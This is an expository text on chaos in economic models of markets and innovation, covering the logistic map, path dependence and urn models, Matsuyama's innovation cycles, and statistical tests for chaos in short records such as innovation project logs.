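Day's hula-hoop industry follows this rule if the price falls in a straight line as output rises. If x is output as a fraction of the amount that would drive the price to zero, revenue is proportional to x(1 − x). Firms spend all of this revenue on the next season's production. The parameter r measures the size of the market relative to the cost of production.

Day describes how output changes as r increases. Below 1, output shrinks to nothing. Between 1 and 3, it settles at the fixed point 1 − 1/r. The slope of the curve at that point is 2 − r, and each season multiplies a small deviation by this slope. At r = 2.8 the slope is −0.8, so if output is 0.01 too high, it is 0.008 too low the next season and 0.0064 too high the season after. At r = 3.2 the slope is −1.2, so deviations grow until output alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80.

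This two-season cycle becomes unstable at r = 1 + √6, or about 3.45, and a four-season cycle replaces it. Cycles of 8 and 16 seasons follow at about 3.544 and 3.564. Each cycle is stable over a range of r less than a quarter as wide as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before r reaches about 3.57. Beyond that value, output is chaotic for most values of r but not all.

The widest exception begins just below r = 3.83, where a cycle of three seasons appears. At r = 3.83, output goes from 0.16 to 0.50 to 0.96 and back to 0.16. Li and Yorke proved that a rule of this kind with a three-step cycle also has chaotic trajectories, and Day and Benhabib used their theorem to prove that economic models can be chaotic. Chaotic trajectories exist at r = 3.83, but a starting point picked at random has no chance of producing one and settles into the three-season cycle instead. A proof that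 relies on this theorem therefore doesn't establish that anyone would observe chaos.

### How fast an error grows

The clearest case is r = 4. Here are two runs that start one millionth apart:

| Season | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

We can see why by writing x as sin²θ. The rule turns it into 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each season doubles the angle θ and any error in it. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely would keep forecasts accurate for only about ten more seasons.

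The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. One season multiplies a small error by the slope of the curve, r(1 − 2x), so the exponent is the average of ln |r(1 − 2x)| along the trajectory. At r = 4 it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 per season. Errors still shrink in about one season in six, when output is between 0.375 and 0.625 and the curve is fairly flat.

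| r | Long-run behaviour | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Steady at 0.64 | −0.22 |
| 3.2 | Alternates between 0.51 and 0.80 | −0.92 |
| 3.5 | Repeats every four seasons | −0.87 |
| 3.83 | Repeats every three seasons | −0.37 |
| 3.9 | Never repeats, stays between 0.095 and 0.975 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | Never repeats, covers the whole range | 0.69 |

A chaotic attractor is a bounded attractor on which the motion never repeats and the Lyapunov exponent is positive. At r = 3.9, for example, output that starts anywhere between 0 and 1 enters the range from 0.095 to 0.975 and never leaves it. The definition requires boundedness because trajectories can also diverge exponentially in predictable systems. If two bank accounts earn the same interest and one starts with slightly more money, the gap between them grows exponentially, but both balances are easy to predict. In a chaotic system, the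 differences between trajectories grow within a limited range, so the rule has to keep folding the trajectories back over one another. The hump in the logistic curve does this by sending a low output and a high output to the same next value.

### Sudden shifts without a shock

When r is just below 1 + √8, the value at which the three-season cycle appears, output alternates between nearly repeating every three seasons and fluctuating irregularly. This is called intermittency. If we plot output against its value three seasons later, the curve almost touches the diagonal, leaving a narrow gap. Output that enters the gap changes only slightly every three seasons, so the market seems to have settled into a regular cycle. Output then leaves the gap and fluctuates wildly until it happens to enter the gap again.

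The regular stretches get longer as r approaches the threshold, with a length proportional to one over the square root of the remaining distance. When r is 0.0001 below the threshold, passing through the gap takes about 110 seasons, and when r is 0.000001 below, it takes about 1,100. A rule under which the regularity always breaks down can therefore still produce a record of 100 regular seasons.

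In a crisis, a chaotic attractor abruptly grows or vanishes as a parameter crosses a threshold. The logistic map has a crisis of each kind. As r rises beyond 3.83, the three-season cycle goes through a series of doublings and becomes three narrow bands, which output visits in turn. Just below r = 3.857, the bands run from 0.133 to 0.174, from 0.445 to 0.555 and from 0.953 to 0.964. Just above it, output ranges from 0.133 to 0.964, an interval about five times as wide as the three bands together. The range widens because the bands have grown until they touch an unstable cycle that had marked the limit of their basin. Output still spends long periods in the old bands but occasionally leaves them.

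The attractor vanishes at r = 4. Above that value, output can exceed 1, and then the price is zero and firms have no revenue for the next season. At r = 4.01, this happens once output comes within 0.025 of one half. The chance of that is about 3 per cent per season, so the industry lasts for about 31 seasons on average. At r = 4.0001, it lasts for about 310.

Until then, its fluctuations look like those at r = 4. This is transient chaos, chaotic motion that lasts for a finite time before the system settles elsewhere. An industry that has survived for 100 seasons is about as likely to collapse in the next season as one that has survived for ten. The collapse is permanent, and it happens without a shock or any change in r. Intermittency, by contrast, produces episodes that come and go.

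Simulations may not reveal whether chaos is transient. Alexeeva, Kuznetsov and Mokaev (2021), in *Study of irregular dynamics in an economic model*, examine equations for a firm's borrowing, capital and workforce, and warn that transient chaos can last for an extremely long time. How long it lasts depends on the starting point and even on the settings of the program that solves the equations. A positive Lyapunov exponent computed over a long run therefore doesn't guarantee a chaotic attractor.

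Random shocks can produce a similar record by pushing a system back and forth between two stable states. Without the shocks, such a system would stay in one state forever, whereas an intermittent system would keep having bursts. The time between jumps also depends heavily on the size of the shocks. If bell-curve shocks push a system out of a stable state about once in 100 seasons, shocks half as large do so roughly once in 100 million. Under intermittency, the wait depends mainly on how close r is to the threshold. Someone who could measure the present state precisely enough could predict a chaotic burst several seasons ahead, but not a jump that depends on shocks that haven't happened yet.

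### Page's definitions of path dependence

In *Path Dependence*, Scott Page (2006) distinguishes two ways history can matter. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened before, or on which period it is. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on what happened before. Every equilibrium-dependent process is also outcome-dependent, but not the reverse.

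Page gives the westward expansion of the United States as a possible example of the difference. Where the population grew in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill.

He also describes an urn in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour. Earlier draws change the odds of the next one, but the urn always tends towards an even split.

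Page also distinguishes processes by how much of the past affects the next outcome. In a state-dependent process, the next outcome depends only on which of a fixed, finite number of states the process is in. In a "phat-dependent" process (Page's anagram of "path"), it depends on which outcomes have occurred but not on their order. In a path-dependent process, the order can matter too.

By this definition, Pólya's urn is only phat-dependent. If the urn starts with one red ball and one blue, drawing red then blue leaves two of each, and so does drawing blue then red. Page makes order matter by doubling the number of balls added at each draw, to 1, 2, 4 and so on. Red then blue now leaves two red balls and three blue, while blue then red leaves three red and two blue.

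A theorem about urns with changing additions in Pemantle's survey implies that one colour takes over this urn completely, although Page states that the urn does not converge to a fixed probability. Red's expected share after each draw equals its current share, so its chance of taking over also equals its current share. This is 40 per cent after red then blue, and 60 per cent after blue then red. The order of the first two adoptions therefore affects which technology is likely to win.

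Many economists use "path dependence" more broadly and would include Pólya's urn, because the colors drawn early affect each color's long-run share. Page's narrower definition is useful when someone claims that the order of events was decisive, which is harder to show than that the events mattered.

Page also uses the Ergodic Theorem to explain when history can have lasting effects. A process has only one long-run distribution if it has a finite number of states, follows fixed rules and can get from any state to any other, so history can matter in the long run only if at least one of these conditions fails. Pólya's urn has no limit on the number of balls, so it has infinitely many possible states. In Arthur's model, the market can't return to an even contest once one technology's lead is large enough.

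A fixed group of people who occasionally choose the wrong technology at random meets all three conditions, so its long-run averages don't depend on its history. But Page accepts that a long-run distribution can be meaningless as a prediction if the process takes too long to reach it.

Page uses urns to show that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium dependence. In one urn, four colours form two pairs, and drawing a ball adds a ball of its partner's colour. Each draw makes the colour drawn less likely to come up next, but each pair's share changes exactly as a colour's share does in Pólya's urn. Complementary technologies could have the same effect without either reinforcing itself.

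Page uses the early car market as an example of increasing returns that probably did not produce path dependence. Petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns, and electric cars initially outsold petrol ones. But petrol was much easier to deliver to a mostly rural population, and Page thinks petrol would win almost every time if history were rerun, though this is an untested judgement.

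### Why sensitivity is not lock-in

Page lists confusing chaos with early path dependence as one of five common misunderstandings. Chaotic systems are extremely sensitive to initial conditions, but they are deterministic, so the starting point fixes everything that follows. In early path dependence, random early outcomes change the odds of later ones without determining them. Page's example is common law, where judges give weight to earlier decisions but sometimes overturn them.

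This is correct, but randomness can't be the whole difference, since Arthur's "small events" are random only to an observer who doesn't know enough. Comparing what an early difference changes in the long run is more informative.

On the chaotic attractor at r = 4, a small change in the starting point changes the whole sequence of booms and slumps but not how common they are. The runs that started at 0.3 and 0.300001 are unrelated after 20 seasons. But the system is ergodic, so its long-run averages are the same from almost any start. Output averages one half, and it is above 0.9 in about 20 per cent of seasons and below 0.1 in another 20 per cent.

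In a reinforcing urn, an early difference can permanently change the averages. The long-run share is hard to predict at first but easier as one technology pulls ahead.

A chaotic market doesn't become more predictable with age. If we can measure output to one part in a million, we can forecast a little less than 20 seasons ahead, whether the market is in its first season or its ten-thousandth. A small shock also has the same eventual effect whenever it comes, unlike in a market that locks in. A brief early subsidy can decide which technology wins an urn market, but on an ergodic chaotic attractor it changes only the timing of the booms.

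### Markets with more than one attractor

An early difference can have a permanent effect in a chaotic system if the system has several attractors. If the boundary between their basins is simple, we can usually tell which attractor a starting point leads to. But basins can be so tangled that starting points leading to different attractors lie close together almost everywhere along the boundary.

Transient chaos produces such basins. Suppose two products are on sale in the market with r = 4.01, and only one survives the eventual collapse. Product A survives if the output that triggers the collapse is slightly below one half, and product B if it is slightly above. The rule and the starting output together determine the winner, and neither product benefits from being popular.

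To name the winner, we have to forecast output until the collapse, with an error much smaller than the gap that triggers it. If we know the starting output to one part in a million, we can forecast for about 15 seasons and name the winner in the roughly 38 per cent of markets that have collapsed by then. At one part in a billion, we can forecast for about 25 seasons and name the winner in about 55 per cent of markets. A thousandfold improvement in measurement still leaves almost half of the outcomes unknown. In Page's terms, this market is equilibrium-dependent. It is chaotic before the collapse, and the outcome is permanent afterwards.

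### Urns with many colours

An urn can also have a chaotic attractor, but not if it has only two colours and adds one ball at a time. The logistic map becomes chaotic because output overshoots its fixed point. In an urn with n balls, one draw changes a share by less than 1/n, so a large urn cannot overshoot by much, and its average motion approaches a solution of a differential equation. With two colours, the share has to settle because a solution of this equation can't reverse direction, which would require it to both rise and fall from the same share.

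With three colours, two shares can vary independently, so the urn's average motion takes place in a plane. The shares can circle forever, as they might if each technology beat one competitor and lost to the other. But the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem shows that they can't be chaotic, because smooth paths in a plane can't cross. With four colours, the motion has three dimensions and chaos becomes possible, though the extra condition in Arthur and his colleagues' convergence theorem for many colours rules it out.

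A random urn can follow such complicated motion closely. Benaïm and Hirsch (1996), in *Asymptotic pseudotrajectories and chain recurrent flows, with applications*, developed a general framework for comparing noisy processes with differential equations. If we start a solution of the equation from the urn's current shares and follow both while the market grows a hundredfold, the largest gap between them is closer to zero the larger the urn is when we start. On a chaotic attractor, even a tiny gap eventually grows, so one solution can't predict the urn forever, and we have to keep restarting it from the urn's actual shares.

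If an urn can still reach an attractor's basin no matter how many balls it holds, it has a positive chance of ending up on that attractor. Pemantle gives this theorem for attractors in general, so it covers chaotic ones. Benaïm, Schreiber and Tarrès (2004), in *Generalized Urn Models of Evolutionary Processes*, extended it to urns that can also lose balls, as a population loses members, provided that the urn is expected to grow at every point on the attractor. Cycles and chaotic attractors may not meet this condition, because a population may grow in one phase and shrink in another. Faure and Schreiber (2014), in *Convergence of generalized urn models to non-equilibrium attractors*, proved that growth only needs to be positive on average over time. They intend their result to cover chaotic attractors, among other cases, but illustrate it with regular cycles in population genetics.

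One family of these urns leads to the replicator equation, in which a type gains share when its payoff exceeds the average:

dxᵢ / dt = xᵢ × (payoff of type i − average payoff)

Here each type's payoff depends on which other types it meets. If this equation has only one fixed point at which all types are present, and no type comes close to dying out, then each type's share, averaged over time, equals its share at that fixed point, even if the shares never settle there. Benaïm and colleagues showed that the same is true of the random urn. An observer could therefore predict the average shares even if they couldn't predict which type will lead at a distant date.

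Chaos in an accumulating market would also be slow. Time in an urn model is the logarithm of the number of adoptions, n, so a small difference between two markets grows in proportion to n^λ, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.1, total adoption has to grow about a thousandfold for the difference to double, which takes ten years if total adoption doubles every year. Chaos can act much faster when customers choose again every season, because earlier purchases don't count toward the new season's shares.

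An urn with four or more colours can have several attractors, some of them chaotic. Early chance events then help determine which attractor the market approaches, just as they determine which technology wins in a two-colour urn. If the attractor is chaotic, each share may stay permanently within a fixed range, but it never settles.

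## Models of innovation that become chaotic

Economists have found chaos in models of how technologies spread, how machines replace one another and how often new products appear. In each case, the result depends heavily on how the model treats time.

### An S-curve in large steps

When a new technology replaces an older one, its logistic curve rises smoothly and then levels off. *Chaos in Nonlinear Dynamics and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Keepin, 1982), an IIASA working paper, considered chaos alongside the logistic model of this replacement. Ten years later, *Chaoslike states can be expected before and after logistic growth* (Modis, 1992), based on work with Alain Debecker, reported that the curve fluctuates erratically when it is put into discrete form.

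In the smooth version, adoption x, as a fraction of its ceiling, grows at the rate ax(1 − x) per year. The simplest discrete version calculates this growth at the start of a step and keeps it fixed until the next one:

next x = x + k × x(1 − x)

k is the product of a and the length of the step in years. Each step multiplies a small deviation from the ceiling by 1 − k, so adoption approaches the ceiling smoothly if k is below 1, overshoots and then settles if k is between 1 and 2, and keeps oscillating if k is above 2. This is the logistic map in different units, with r = 1 + k, so chaos begins when k is about 2.57.

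That requires a very long step. The smooth curve takes 4.4/a years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. If that rise takes 20 years, the step must exceed nine years for lasting oscillations and almost 12 years for chaos. A step that long is more realistic for 13-year periodical cicadas, whose generations don't overlap, than for buyers who can look at the market every month.

The chaos comes from assuming that nobody changes course between readings of the market. Measuring at long intervals isn't enough to cause it. If we read the smooth curve once every 12 years, each reading is closer to the ceiling than the last. A long delay without steps doesn't cause chaos either. If growth responds continuously to how full the market was τ years ago, adoption in the 20-year example overshoots repeatedly once τ exceeds about seven years, but it settles into a regular cycle.

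These oscillations also require adoption to exceed its ceiling. Market share can't exceed 100 per cent, so the simple version can describe only a quantity such as annual sales, which can rise above the level that demand will sustain.

The simple version can't explain erratic growth at the beginning, because a small x grows by a factor of 1 + k at each step. Modis reports that his discrete form can explain it, and that it links early false starts, a steep initial rise and instability at the top. He gives industrial examples in which logistic growth alternates with irregular fluctuations. If he is right, a failed early launch and a volatile mature market may have the same explanation. But we would expect irregular early sales anyway. If an average of 25 customers a year buy a product independently, chance alone makes annual sales vary by about 20 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for 2,500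 customers.

None of this creates lock-in. The fluctuations don't change the ceiling, and the model has no competing technology that could become permanently dominant through an early accident.

### Random inventions and competing machines

*Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model* (Silverberg and Lehnert, 1993) models an economy with several technologies. Innovations arrive at random times and are embodied in capital, so firms can use an improvement only by buying new machines. Machines of different vintages then compete. The main variables in such a model are the amounts of capital in each vintage. Selection makes it nonlinear, because how fast a vintage gains share depends on how much more profitable it is than the others in use.

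A simplified example shows why the timing of inventions matters. Suppose the capital in each vintage grows at a rate equal to its profit rate, and a new vintage starts with 1 per cent of all capital and earns 10 percentage points a year more than the old one. The new vintage takes 46 years to reach half of all capital. Now suppose a third vintage arrives, also with 1 per cent of capital, and earns 10 points more than the second. If it arrives in year 60, the second vintage already has 80 per cent of the capital. If it arrives in year 20, the second vintage never gets more than about 26 per cent. A technology can therefore fail to become dominant because its successor came early, and even if it does become dominant, it remains so only temporarily.

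This example is irregular but not chaotic. Two runs with the same invention dates and almost the same starting shares stay close together, so all the irregularity comes from the dates. For selection to add chaos, the profit gaps would have to depend on the state of the economy. Rapid growth might raise wages and make old machines unprofitable all at once. The quotation marks around "evolutionary chaos" in the title are appropriate, since chaos is deterministic and a model with random inventions isn't. To measure the feedback's contribution, one would have to hold the invention dates fixed and check whether small differences between runs still grow.

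Silverberg and Verspagen explain in *From the Artificial to the Endogenous* that such models are appealing because structural shifts in an economy often come suddenly by historical standards and without any apparent outside cause. A model that can produce these shifts from ordinary competition doesn't need a special event to explain each one.

### Matsuyama's waves of innovation

*Growing Through Cycles* (Matsuyama, 1999) models an economy without randomness. The economy alternates between growing by accumulating capital and growing by inventing new types of intermediate goods. The working paper of the same name (Matsuyama, 1996) describes one phase with high investment, faster output growth, competitive markets and no innovation, and another with high innovation, slower growth and more monopoly. Economists call these phases the Solow and Romer regimes, after the growth theories of Robert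 Solow and Paul Romer.

The alternation occurs because monopolies expire. An inventor pays a fixed cost to develop a good and can charge a monopoly price for one period. After that, anyone can make the good, so its price falls to cost and buyers want more of it. An old good therefore uses θ times as much capital as a new one, even counting the capital spent on developing the new one. A wave of inventions uses little capital at first but much more a period later, leaving none for further inventions.

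The state of the economy is a single number, x, the capital available divided by the capital that all existing goods would absorb at that point. If x is below 1, there is nothing left over and nobody innovates. If x is above 1, the surplus pays for new goods, and the number of goods grows by a factor of 1 + θ(x − 1). Gardini, Sushko and Naimzada (2008), in *Growing through chaotic intervals*, write the model as

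next x = G × x^(1 − 1/σ) if x is below 1

next x = G × x / [1 + θ(x − 1)] if x is above 1

The growth potential, G, is the factor by which capital grows per period while the economy is innovating. The elasticity, σ, measures how readily buyers substitute one good for another. It also determines θ = (1 − 1/σ)^(1−σ), which rises from 1 towards about 2.72 as σ increases.

The nonlinearity is the bend at x = 1, where innovation starts. When x is below 1, more capital now means a higher x next period, but above 1 it leads to so many new goods that x is lower next period.

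At σ = 5, θ is 2.44. If G is 1.2, the economy settles into a cycle in which x alternates between about 0.98 and 1.18. The number of goods grows by 45 per cent in one period and not at all in the next.

Output varies much less. Capital grows by a factor of G in a period of innovation and by G × x^(−1/σ) in a period without it, and output follows capital because people save a fixed share. Growth is faster in periods without innovation, which explains Matsuyama's finding that the economy can grow faster through cycles than on a steady path. But in the long run x never falls far enough to raise the growth factor by 0.7 per cent, whatever the value of σ. The model can therefore explain waves of invention, but not large booms and slumps in output.

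### When the waves become chaotic

If G is below 1, the economy eventually stops growing. If G is above 1, the economy has a balanced path on which capital and the number of goods grow at the same rate. Each period multiplies a small deviation from this path by −(θ − 1)/G, so the path is stable only if G exceeds θ − 1. Fast growth stabilizes the economy because capital keeps up with the amount needed to produce old goods.

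Below that value, the economy has a two-period cycle or chaos. Gardini and Sushko (2019), in *Growing through chaos in the Matsuyama map via subcritical flip bifurcation*, derived an exact formula for the value of G at which the two-period cycle loses stability. It gives these ranges:

| σ | Chaos | Two-period cycle | Steady innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | G from 1 to 1.25 | G above 1.25 |
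| 5 | G from 1 to 1.07 | 1.07 to 1.44 | Above 1.44 |
| 6 | 1 to 1.11 | 1.11 to 1.49 | Above 1.49 |
| 10 | 1 to 1.19 | 1.19 to 1.58 | Above 1.58 |
| 20 | 1 to 1.25 | 1.25 to 1.65 | Above 1.65 |

Chaos is possible only if σ exceeds about 3.825. As G rises past 1, the fixed point reaches the bend and the economy can go straight from stagnation to chaos, a change called a border-collision bifurcation. The fluctuations start from zero size at G = 1, however, so an observer would see them grow gradually. The logistic map, by contrast, becomes chaotic through a series of period doublings. The economist Anjan Mukherji had expected such a series in this model too, but Gardini and colleagues argue that the model's only stable cycles have one or two periods.

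The model also has no three-period cycle, so Li and Yorke's theorem can't establish chaos here. Gardini and colleagues show instead that when both the fixed point and the two-period cycle are unstable, the chaotic attractor fills whole intervals, so almost any starting point leads to visible chaos.

Even so, much about the economy remains predictable. At σ = 5 and G = 1.05, x visits four narrow intervals in a fixed order:

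| Step | Range of x | Growth in the number of goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.049 to 1.050 | About 12 per cent |
| 2 | 0.983 to 0.984 | None |
| 3 | 1.035 to 1.037 | About 9 per cent |
| 4 | 0.999 to 1.001 | Between none and 0.2 per cent |

The sequence then starts again. The Lyapunov exponent is positive, about 0.12 per period, but errors can't grow beyond the width of an interval. We can predict which periods in the distant future will bring a large wave of inventions, but not whether a given fourth step will bring a few inventions or none. Gardini and colleagues compare the movement inside each interval to small random shocks.

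The uncertainty is greater at higher σ. At σ = 15 and G = 1.09, x alternates between two intervals. In one, the number of goods grows by 13 to 24 per cent, and in the other by zero to 3 per cent. Innovation always resumes after one period without it, but it can continue for three or more periods before it stops.

The 2008 analysis relied partly on graphs, and Gardini and Sushko corrected its account of how the two-period cycle breaks down. They proved that the cycle loses stability abruptly and calculated that it coexists with the chaotic intervals just before then. In that range, the economy returns to the cycle after a small shock but not after a large one. They call the loss of stability catastrophic and irreversible because slightly raising G again doesn't immediately bring the cycle back.

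These words exaggerate its practical importance. The two attractors coexist over a range of G less than 0.0001 wide, so a tiny further increase restores the cycle. The jump is also modest. At σ = 5, the number of goods grows by 15 per cent in each wave before the jump, and by roughly 18 and 13 per cent in alternate waves after it.

Outside that range, x approaches the same attractor from almost any starting value, so the model has no lock-in. A temporary subsidy for innovation can't permanently change the pattern of waves, although it can leave the economy permanently richer if it adds to capital. The goods are all alike, and none becomes more attractive as it gains users, so the model can't be used to predict which technology will win.

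A change in G can have a lasting effect on the pattern. Gardini and Sushko show that a later model by Miho Sunaga, which adds banks and other financial intermediaries, is the same map with rescaled variables. If its financial parameter doubles the capital needed before innovation starts, the effective G falls by 13 per cent at σ = 5, enough to move an economy from a regular cycle at G = 1.2 to chaos at about 1.04.

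### Implausible parameters and time steps

Chaos in these models may reflect the modellers' choices more than it reflects innovation. Saeed and Bach (1992), in *Chaos out of Stiff Models*, accept that real systems with several interacting oscillations may be chaotic. But they argue that researchers in system dynamics, which simulates feedback in firms and economies, often forced simple models into chaos by misspecifying their structure and parameters. The results had little relevance to practical problems. The changes also made the models stiff, meaning they combined very fast and very slow processes, which makes simulations prone to numerical error.

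Matsuyama's model had this kind of problem at first. The first proof that it could be chaotic, by Tapan Mitra, used σ = 50, and Mukherji later found an example at σ = 22. Both relied on a condition that the model can meet only if σ exceeds about 21.2, but Matsuyama considered values from 5 to 20 plausible and 6 the most likely. Gardini and colleagues later answered this part of the objection by finding chaos throughout the plausible range.

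They also argue that if the values of G that give a two-period cycle are plausible, some of the neighbouring values that give chaos must be too. This is a weak argument, because the range of plausible values could end before the chaotic ones begin. It is better to judge plausibility by how fast the economy grows and how long a period lasts.

Each period in this model lasts as long as an inventor's monopoly. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, chaos requires monopolies shorter than about five and a half years at σ = 6, or 11 years at σ = 20. Such short monopolies may be reasonable for products that competitors can copy quickly, but not for a drug with a 20-year patent. The model also assumes that all inventions from one period lose protection together, which helps to keep the waves synchronized, but real monopolies expire at different times.

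In the model, σ also determines how income is divided, because workers receive a share 1/σ of output. Chaos requires σ above 3.825, which means a labour share below about 26 per cent, and any cycle at all requires a share below 50 per cent. In most rich countries, workers receive more than half of national income. Counting the return on education and skills as income from capital would lower the share of labour in the narrow sense. Without some such reinterpretation, a value of σ that fits how buyers substitute between products doesn't fit how income is divided.

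Modellers have sometimes revised a model's structure because its results were unrealistic. Sushko, Gardini and Puu (2010) describe a business-cycle model that originally produced "enormous" growth rates when the economy was cycling. Adding capital reduced these rates to a fraction of their former size, but Sushko and colleagues still call the model much oversimplified. Matsuyama and Ushchev (2022), in *Destabilizing Effects of Market Size in the Dynamics of Innovation*, examined market size as a source of instability, which matters because market size can change much faster than buyers' willingness to substitute.

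A separate objection is that firms in Day's hula-hoop industry might foresee a glut. They would then cut production or store part of their output, and if enough firms did this, the booms and collapses would shrink.

Evolutionary economists reply that firms don't plan like this. Silverberg and Verspagen, in *Economic Dynamics and Behavioral Adaptation*, point out that managers face fundamental uncertainty, have limited information, and often use simple rules of thumb. That is a fair description of many firms, but it doesn't justify every rule, because a manager may abandon a rule of thumb after repeated gluts.

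The objection applies less to Matsuyama's model. The inventors in it already respond to expected profits, and only saving follows a fixed rule. He later replaced that rule with people who plan over an infinite future, and the economy still alternated between periods of high investment and periods of high innovation, perhaps unsurprisingly, since output growth hardly differs between the phases and savers have little to gain by smoothing it. The alternation can therefore persist when people plan ahead, but chaos occurs in a narrower range of parameters than alternation does.

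*Two-dimensional Constrained Chaos and Time in Innovation* (Yano and Furukawa, 2019) applies chaos to a much longer period. Its model has two state variables and includes the time innovation takes and intellectual property protection. Yano and Furukawa propose that the explosive industrial take-offs of the past two and a half centuries and the long waves named after the economist Nikolai Kondratieff, which last about 50 years, are parts of a single chaotic process. Because this process is ergodic, the same rules would produce industrial revolutions again, so an industrial revolution would not be a regime shift or a lucky accident that locked the world into growth. However, the period contains only about five long waves, which many different models could fit.

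## Searching for chaos in records of innovation

Five long waves are far too few observations to look for chaos in innovation, so researchers have used monthly patent counts and logs of events in innovation projects. They don't know what rule produced these records, or whether there was one. They usually rebuild the system's state from each record, measure two properties of chaotic attractors, and check whether a random process could have given the same measurements.

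### Rebuilding the state from one series

A single series rarely shows the whole state of a system. We can't predict a pendulum's next position from its current one alone, because we don't know which way it is swinging, but we can work that out if we also know where it was a moment ago. Researchers therefore replace each value in a series with a list of m values, the current one and m − 1 earlier ones at equal intervals. With monthly patent counts and m = 3, each point consists of the counts for three successive months, and the series becomes a path through three-dimensional space.

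In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved that this path almost always reproduces the attractor of a deterministic system if m is more than twice the attractor's dimension. The path distorts the attractor's shape but keeps different states separate. The theorem assumes measurements without noise.

In the hula-hoop market at r = 4, output in one season has no correlation with output in any other, so a test for linear relationships would not distinguish the record from noise. But if we plot each season's output against the previous season's, every point lies on the curve 4x(1 − x), whereas independent random numbers would scatter over the whole square.

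Crude measurements can hide the rule completely. Suppose someone records only whether each season's output is above or below one half. If the starting output is drawn at random from the market's long-run distribution, this record has the same probabilities as a series of fair coin tosses, so no test can tell them apart. *Statistics, Probability and Chaos* (Berliner, 1992) reviews the close mathematical links between chaos and probability.

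### Measuring dimension and error growth

The correlation dimension describes how the rebuilt points fill the space around them. To find it, we calculate the fraction of all pairs of points that are within a distance ε of each other. Halving ε halves this fraction if the points lie along a line, and quarters it if they lie on a surface. In general, the fraction is proportional to ε^D for small ε, where D is the correlation dimension and need not be a whole number.

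Independent random numbers fill whatever space we put them in, so D rises with m, but in a deterministic system D stops rising once m is large enough. For the hula-hoop market, D stays close to 1 whether we use two, three or four seasons.

Some series without chaos also have a low D. A steady upward trend traces a line, so its dimension is about 1. A random walk has a D of about 2, since many of its points are close together only because they are close in time. Leaving such pairs out of the count reduces this error.

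To estimate the Lyapunov exponent, we find pairs of points that are close together but come from different times, follow each pair forward, and average the logarithm of the distance between them. In a chaotic system this average rises in a straight line until the distance is about as large as the attractor, and the slope of the line is the exponent.

Noise can also give a positive exponent. Among 60 independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a typical number is about 1/120 away from its nearest neighbour. The numbers that follow these two in the sequence are on average 1/3 apart, a 40-fold increase in one step, which gives an exponent of about 3.7. The full graph would show the mistake, because the distance jumps in the first step and then stays level instead of rising steadily.

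### How much data the estimates need

Both estimates depend on points that are close together. In a series of N observations from an attractor of dimension D, a typical point has roughly N × 0.1^D others within a tenth of the attractor's width. To follow errors from most starting points, we need at least one such neighbour for each, so we need at least 10^D observations. That is 100 observations for an attractor of dimension 2 and 1,000 for one of dimension 3, which would take 83 years to collect at one a month.

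The correlation dimension needs less data because it uses all pairs of points, about N²/2 of them, but estimating a slope still requires a fair number of pairs at small distances. Measuring more often helps little because points added between existing ones don't show what happens when the system returns to a similar state.

Kaashoek and van Dijk, in *On the Use of Descriptive Measures for Chaos in Economic Time Series*, examine whether the two measures are useful for a series of 200 observations, which they consider medium-length in economics. By the rule above, 200 observations are enough to follow errors only if the dimension is below about 2.3. Even laboratory records can be too short. Müller, Maiwald and colleagues re-examined the evidence for chaos in fluid flowing through collapsible tubes, and noted that researchers had not recorded many of the most suggestive oscillations for long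 enough to examine them fully.

### Comparing the data with random surrogates

Random series can also give a low dimension or a positive exponent, so researchers apply the same calculations to surrogates, artificial random series that share some of the data's simple statistics. The easiest surrogate to make is a shuffled copy of the data, like those Boulton and colleagues used for electric cars, but almost any persistent series will differ from its shuffled copies, even if it isn't chaotic.

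A stricter method splits the series into regular waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The resulting surrogate keeps the original's correlations between months a given distance apart, but none of its nonlinear structure. If a researcher makes 19 surrogates, a real series with no nonlinear structure would have a lower dimension than all of them by chance one time in 20.

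Passing the test rules out one kind of random process, but it doesn't establish chaos. The surrogates' statistical properties stay the same from beginning to end, so a random series whose average jumps halfway through, for example after a change in the law, can differ from its surrogates as clearly as a chaotic one.

*On Behalf Of Naïveté* argues more generally for such comparisons. It recommends tough criteria for theories about time series, because a record such as 30 annual counts of steel mills supports many interpretations. It also argues that organizational researchers should take seriously the hypothesis that behaviour is largely random.

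### Events in innovation projects

Cheng and Van de Ven (1996), in *Learning the Innovation Journey*, studied the development of two biomedical innovations. They turned records of events into time series and used several diagnostics to decide whether each series was periodic, chaotic or random. The teams' actions and outcomes looked chaotic in the first stage of development and periodic in the last. Events outside the projects looked random in both.

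They interpret the early period as learning by discovery, in which a team explores more and more possibilities, and the later period as learning by testing, in which it narrows them down. They add that other studies would have to confirm the findings.

The result for outside events supports the study, since the diagnostics don't find chaos in everything. But a team's actions are probably more persistent than outside events, because one busy month often follows another. A random series with this persistence differs from pure noise without being chaotic. Dooley and Van de Ven (1999), in *Explaining Complex Organizational Dynamics*, later used a longer list of possible patterns that included white noise, which has no persistence, and pink noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones.

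A more basic problem for any study of this type is that the records are short. A ten-year project recorded monthly gives 120 values, or 60 for each half. Even if the attractor has only two dimensions, most of those 60 points have no neighbour within a tenth of its width. Projects also change as teams grow, money runs out, and clinical trials impose a timetable. The finding that work becomes more regular is therefore more believable than the finding that the early irregularity was chaos, since random discoveries followed by scheduled tests would produce the same change.

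### Patents in software, semiconductors and biotechnology

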